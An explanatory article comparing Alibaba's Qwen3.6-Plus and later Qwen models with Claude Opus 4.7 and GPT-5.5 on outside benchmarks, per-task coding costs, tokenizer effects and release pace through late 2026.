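Artificial Analysis scored Qwen3.6-Plus at 50 on its Intelligence Index, which combined ten tests in April. Its *Opus 4.7* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.7 a score of 57, plus or minus about one point, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 then scored three points higher than those three models, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026).

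Gemini 3.1 Pro was already available when Alibaba released Qwen3.6-Plus, so Plus started about seven points behind the best American models and was ten points behind three weeks later.

The results for individual tests, all given as percentages, show where the gap was. Design for Online's model directory copied them from Artificial Analysis, on pages including *OpenAI* and *Anthropic*.

| Test | Qwen3.6-Plus | Max-Preview | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
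|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 88.2 | 88.8 | 91.4 | 93.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 25.7 | 28.9 | 39.6 | 44.3 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 40.7 | 46.9 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard (command-line tasks) | 43.9 | 43.9 | 51.5 | 60.6 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 69.7 | 69.7 | 70.3 | 74.3 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 75.2 | 76.6 | 58.6 | 75.9 |
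| τ²-Bench Telecom (customer service) | 97.7 | 95.9 | 88.6 | 93.9 |

Both Qwen models beat Claude Opus 4.7 on following instructions and customer service, and Plus had the best customer-service score of the four models. Both Qwen models clearly trailed the American models on expert questions and programming.

In outside testing, Max-Preview improved on Plus most in SciCode, by 6.2 points, which supports Alibaba's claim of a 6.3-point gain. The two Qwen models have identical scores on two other tests, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

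The directory also lists an "Agentic Index" on which Plus scores 70.8 and Claude Opus 4.7 scores 70.1. The listed figures match a plain average of Terminal-Bench Hard and τ²-Bench Telecom, a customer-service test, so Plus leads only because of its τ²-Bench Telecom score. Artificial Analysis treats GDPval-AA, which covers office work in 44 occupations, as its main test of agents. OpenRouter lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 43.1% and Plus at 24.8% on that test.

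### Short questions and long jobs

Vals AI tested Qwen3.6-Plus and Claude Opus 4.7 on a wider range of work. The size of the gap depended much more on the length of the job than on its subject:

| Subject | Test | Qwen3.6-Plus | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | LiveCodeBench | 86.0% | 85.1% | −0.9 |
| Programming | SWE-bench Verified | 73.4% | 82.0% | 8.6 |
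| Programming | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 53.2% | 68.5% | 15.3 |
| Programming | Code Migration | 11.1% | 43.9% | 32.8 |
| Programming | Vibe Code Bench | 25.6% | 71.0% | 45.4 |
| Law | LegalBench | 84.2% | 85.3% | 1.1 |
| Law | Legal Research Bench | 14.9% | 38.5% | 23.6 |
| Tax | TaxEval | 74.7% | 75.3% | 0.6 |
| Tax | Tax Agent Bench | 7.7% | 23.7% | 16.0 |

Plus was slightly ahead on LiveCodeBench, which consists of self-contained programming problems. The models nearly tied on LegalBench and TaxEval, which also consist mostly of separate questions. Claude had a clear lead on tasks that required researching a legal question, carrying out tax work or building a whole application.

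Compounding errors would produce this pattern. Suppose a job has 50 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, of its jobs, while one that gets each step right 97% of the time finishes only about 22%. Real agents can notice and repair some mistakes, so this calculation understates how many jobs they finish, but it shows how two models with similar exam scores can perform very differently on long jobs.

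This matters for Qwen3.6-Plus in particular because Alibaba marketed it for long agent tasks. Those were the tasks on which it trailed most.

### The makers' own figures

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the makers' figures give the same order:

| Model | Score | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 61.6% | Alibaba |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 65.4% | Alibaba, from its stated gain over Plus |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.4% | OpenAI's comparison table |
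| GPT-5.5 | 82.7% | OpenAI |

Alibaba gave its models three hours per task. OpenAI ran its own models at the highest reasoning setting in a research environment, which it says may differ slightly from the product customers use. With set-ups this different, the four-point gap between Max-Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 is too small to trust, though GPT-5.5's lead is large enough.

Local AI Master lists SWE-bench Verified scores of 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 88.7% for GPT-5.5, but doesn't say who ran the tests. Alibaba reported 78.8% for Qwen3.6-Plus, 8.8 points below Claude. Vals AI measured scores more than five points lower for both Claude and Qwen3.6-Plus, but found nearly the same gap between them, 8.6 points.

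OpenAI's table puts GPT-5.5 behind Claude Opus 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro, with 58.6% against 64.3%. On τ²-Bench Telecom, the order of GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.6-Plus depends on who tested GPT-5.5. OpenAI reported 98.0% for GPT-5.5, just above the 97.7% that Artificial Analysis measured for Qwen3.6-Plus, but Artificial Analysis measured 93.9% for GPT-5.5.

Artificial Analysis found that GPT-5.5 recalled more facts than any other model but had a hallucination rate of 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one.

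### The cost of one coding task

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both cost $5 per million input tokens. A million output tokens cost $25 with Claude and $30 with GPT-5.5. On OpenRouter, Plus costs about a fifteenth as much as either model for input and about a thirteenth as much as Claude for output. Max-Preview cost exactly four times as much as Plus, at $1.30 for input and $7.80 for output, according to Design for Online.

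The cost of a task depends on both a model's list price and the number of tokens it uses, which varies between models. On the Intelligence Index, Qwen3.6-Plus produced 100 million output tokens and Claude Opus 4.7 produced 102 million. GPT-5.5 used about 40% fewer than GPT-5.4's 121 million, or roughly 73 million.

Token counts for the same input also differ between the models. Anthropic gave Opus 4.7 a new tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, and warned that it could produce up to 35% more tokens from the same text. In *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, Summerville checked this on more than a million OpenRouter requests from users who had switched from Opus 4.6. OpenRouter also makes its own count for each request, based mainly on one token per four characters, which gave Summerville a fixed measure to compare with Anthropic's count. The new tokenizer produced 32% to 34% more tokens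 for prompts of more than 10,000 tokens, and 42% to 45% more for shorter prompts, which is above Anthropic's stated maximum.

The table uses a hypothetical coding session in which an agent sends Qwen3.6-Plus a million prompt tokens, 800,000 of them reread from the cache, and the model writes 20,000. This total is somewhat less than the 1.67 million tokens Plus averaged per SWE-bench problem. The table adjusts the other models' output by their totals on the Intelligence Index. It also adds a third to Claude's input, which assumes that Qwen and GPT-5.5 split text about as finely as Opus 4.6 did.

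| | Qwen3.6-Plus | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input tokens | 200,000 | 266,000 | 200,000 |
| Tokens reread from the cache | 800,000 | 1,064,000 | 800,000 |
| Output tokens | 20,000 | 20,400 | 14,500 |
| Cost of new input | $0.065 | $1.33 | $1.00 |
| Cost of cached input | $0.026 | $0.53 | $0.40 |
| Cost of output | $0.039 | $0.51 | $0.44 |
| Total | $0.13 | $2.37 | $1.84 |

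Cached input costs $0.0325 per million tokens for Plus and $0.50 for Claude. For GPT-5.5 it also works out to $0.50, based on a blended price of $4.35 that Artificial Analysis calculates from 70% cached input, 20% new input at $5 and 10% output at $30 (0.7c + 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 30 = 4.35, where c is the cached price). The totals leave out the extra fee that some providers charge for storing text in the cache.

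By this estimate, Claude Opus 4.7 costs about 18 times as much as Plus, and GPT-5.5 about 14 times. Without the adjustments, Claude would have cost $1.90 and GPT-5.5 $2.00. The adjustments raise Claude's bill by 25%, which is plausible because Summerville found that users who switched to Opus 4.7 paid 12% to 27% more for the same amount of text, except on very short prompts.

The gap in input prices is smaller in practice because Claude's users reuse more stored text. The effective input price of Opus 4.7, averaged across the companies that host it on OpenRouter, is about $2.12 per million tokens, 12 times the $0.175 for Qwen3.6-Plus.

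A cheap attempt is only a bargain if failure is cheap too. On SWE-bench Verified, Vals AI found that Plus failed 26.6% of the time and Claude 18.0%. If each failure costs F dollars of a developer's time, the two models cost the same when

0.13 + 0.266F = 2.37 + 0.180F,

which gives an F of about $26. Plus is the better buy if someone can spot and discard a bad patch in a few minutes. Claude is the better buy if a bad patch takes an hour to untangle. On jobs where the gap in success is 30 points instead of nine, the threshold falls to about $7.50.

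At medium reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 matched Claude Opus 4.7's best score on the Intelligence Index for about $1,200, a quarter of what Claude cost. A developer who needed that level of ability could therefore save a lot while still using an American model.

### Four releases and the pace of progress

Alibaba released four Qwen3.6 models in April, while Anthropic and OpenAI released one flagship each. The number of releases is poor evidence that Alibaba was moving faster.

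Of the three models that followed Plus, only Max-Preview improved on Alibaba's previous best, and its gains on the Artificial Analysis tests were uneven. The other two were small models that scored below Plus on coding in Alibaba's own tests. Max-Preview was larger, at about a trillion parameters according to OpenRouter, though Artificial Analysis says Alibaba has not disclosed the figure. It was also unfinished and accepted only text.

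Release counts also depend on how a company packages its models. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 Pro alongside GPT-5.5, but *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* describes the two as the same model. Counting them separately would add one release to OpenAI's total.

Gains on a fixed test are a better measure of pace. GPT-5.5 raised the top score on the Intelligence Index by three points. Claude Opus 4.7 scored four points higher than Opus 4.6 and used about 35% fewer output tokens. Qwen3.6-Plus, by contrast, roughly matched Qwen3.5-Plus on Vals AI's broad April index.

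The frequent releases did help developers. Doubleword, which sells access to open models, describes Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as an update to the Qwen3.5 version that prioritized stability and practical usefulness after community feedback. The earlier model was about two months old, so users didn't have to wait long for a correction. The models also suited very different budgets, from free, downloadable weights to a preview that cost four times as much as Plus. A company could send simple jobs to the 35B model and harder ones to Max-Preview without learning a new supplier's system.

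Frequent replacement also creates work for users. OpenRouter scheduled Max-Preview's withdrawal for 9 October, less than six months after listing it, and told users to move to Qwen3.8-Max. Anthropic warned that old prompts could give unexpected results in Opus 4.7, which followed instructions more literally than earlier versions, and advised users to adjust their prompts. A company that tests carefully before each switch may prefer fewer, larger releases.

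### Qwen3.7-Max, Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen4-Max

Qwen3.7-Max, which Artificial Analysis dates to 19 May, is stronger evidence of Alibaba's pace than the April releases. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* gives it 56.6 on the Intelligence Index. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 57.2 in that article, as it had in April, which suggests that the index had not changed. Qwen3.7-Max was therefore within a point of Claude Opus 4.7 about five weeks after Anthropic released that model, and much closer to GPT-5.5 than Qwen3.6-Plus had been.

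Part of Qwen3.7-Max's improvement over Plus came from moving to a more expensive class of model. Max cost $2.50 per million input tokens, five times Alibaba's own price for Plus, and $7.50 per million output tokens, two and a half times Alibaba's price for Plus. Its hallucination rate was low, at 23%, partly because it declined to answer more than half the questions.

Qwen3.8-Max, released on 3 August, ranked fifth on Artificial Analysis' index, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, and first on a test of banking agents. SiliconANGLE's *Alibaba debuts Qwen3.8-Max model with 2.4T parameters* (2026) reported that it was 37 points behind the best version of Claude Opus 5, then Anthropic's latest model, in Arena's votes on web interfaces. With that gap, Qwen should win about 45% of votes between the two. TechNode's *Alibaba launches next-gen Qwen3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026)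 placed Qwen behind only the Claude series in Arena's rankings. Voters judge how a page looks and works in a short trial, so their votes are good evidence about interface design and weaker evidence about long engineering jobs.

Alibaba opened a preview of Qwen4-Max on 11 November and made it generally available on 16 November. TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026) lists QwenWork, Alibaba's office platform, among the products that offer the model. Alibaba said lower prices and fewer tokens cut the average cost of a task on its own Work360 benchmark from 26.58 yuan with Qwen3.8-Max to 11.16 yuan with Qwen4-Max.

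Alibaba's models do less well in outside rankings. The highest Chinese model in Artificial Analysis' late-November ranking was Kimi K3.1 Pro, in 11th place, so Qwen4-Max ranked lower if it was included.

| Alibaba model | Place on Artificial Analysis' index | Alibaba's price, input / output | Claude Opus price at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max, May | Fifth or seventh, depending on how reasoning settings are counted | $2.50 / $7.50 | $5 / $25 |
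| Qwen3.8-Max, August | Fifth | $2 / $6 | $5 / $25 |
| Qwen4-Max, November | Below 11th, if included | Lower than Qwen3.8-Max | $4 / $20 |

Artificial Analysis had rebuilt the index, so the fall in rank doesn't prove that Alibaba fell further behind its competitors. Version 5.0.1 has nine tests, including new ones on office work, automation and difficult coding. Scores on the new scale are much lower. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* gives that model 44, and Artificial Analysis estimates 28 for Qwen3.6-Max-Preview. Neither score can be compared with the 50 that Qwen3.6-Plus received in April. The new tests also put more weight on long agent tasks, where Qwen3.6-Plus had trailed most, so the same difference in ability could now produce a wider gap in scores.

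The price advantage of Alibaba's best models is much smaller than that of Plus in April. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens reread from the cache with Claude Opus 5.5, less than the $0.25 Alibaba charged for Qwen3.8-Max. A coding task with 200,000 new input tokens, 800,000 cached tokens and 20,000 output tokens would cost $1.36 on Claude Opus 5.5, about twice the $0.72 it would cost on Qwen3.8-Max. This comparison assumes that both models need the same number of tokens. Qwen4-Max's lower prices should widen Alibaba's advantage again.
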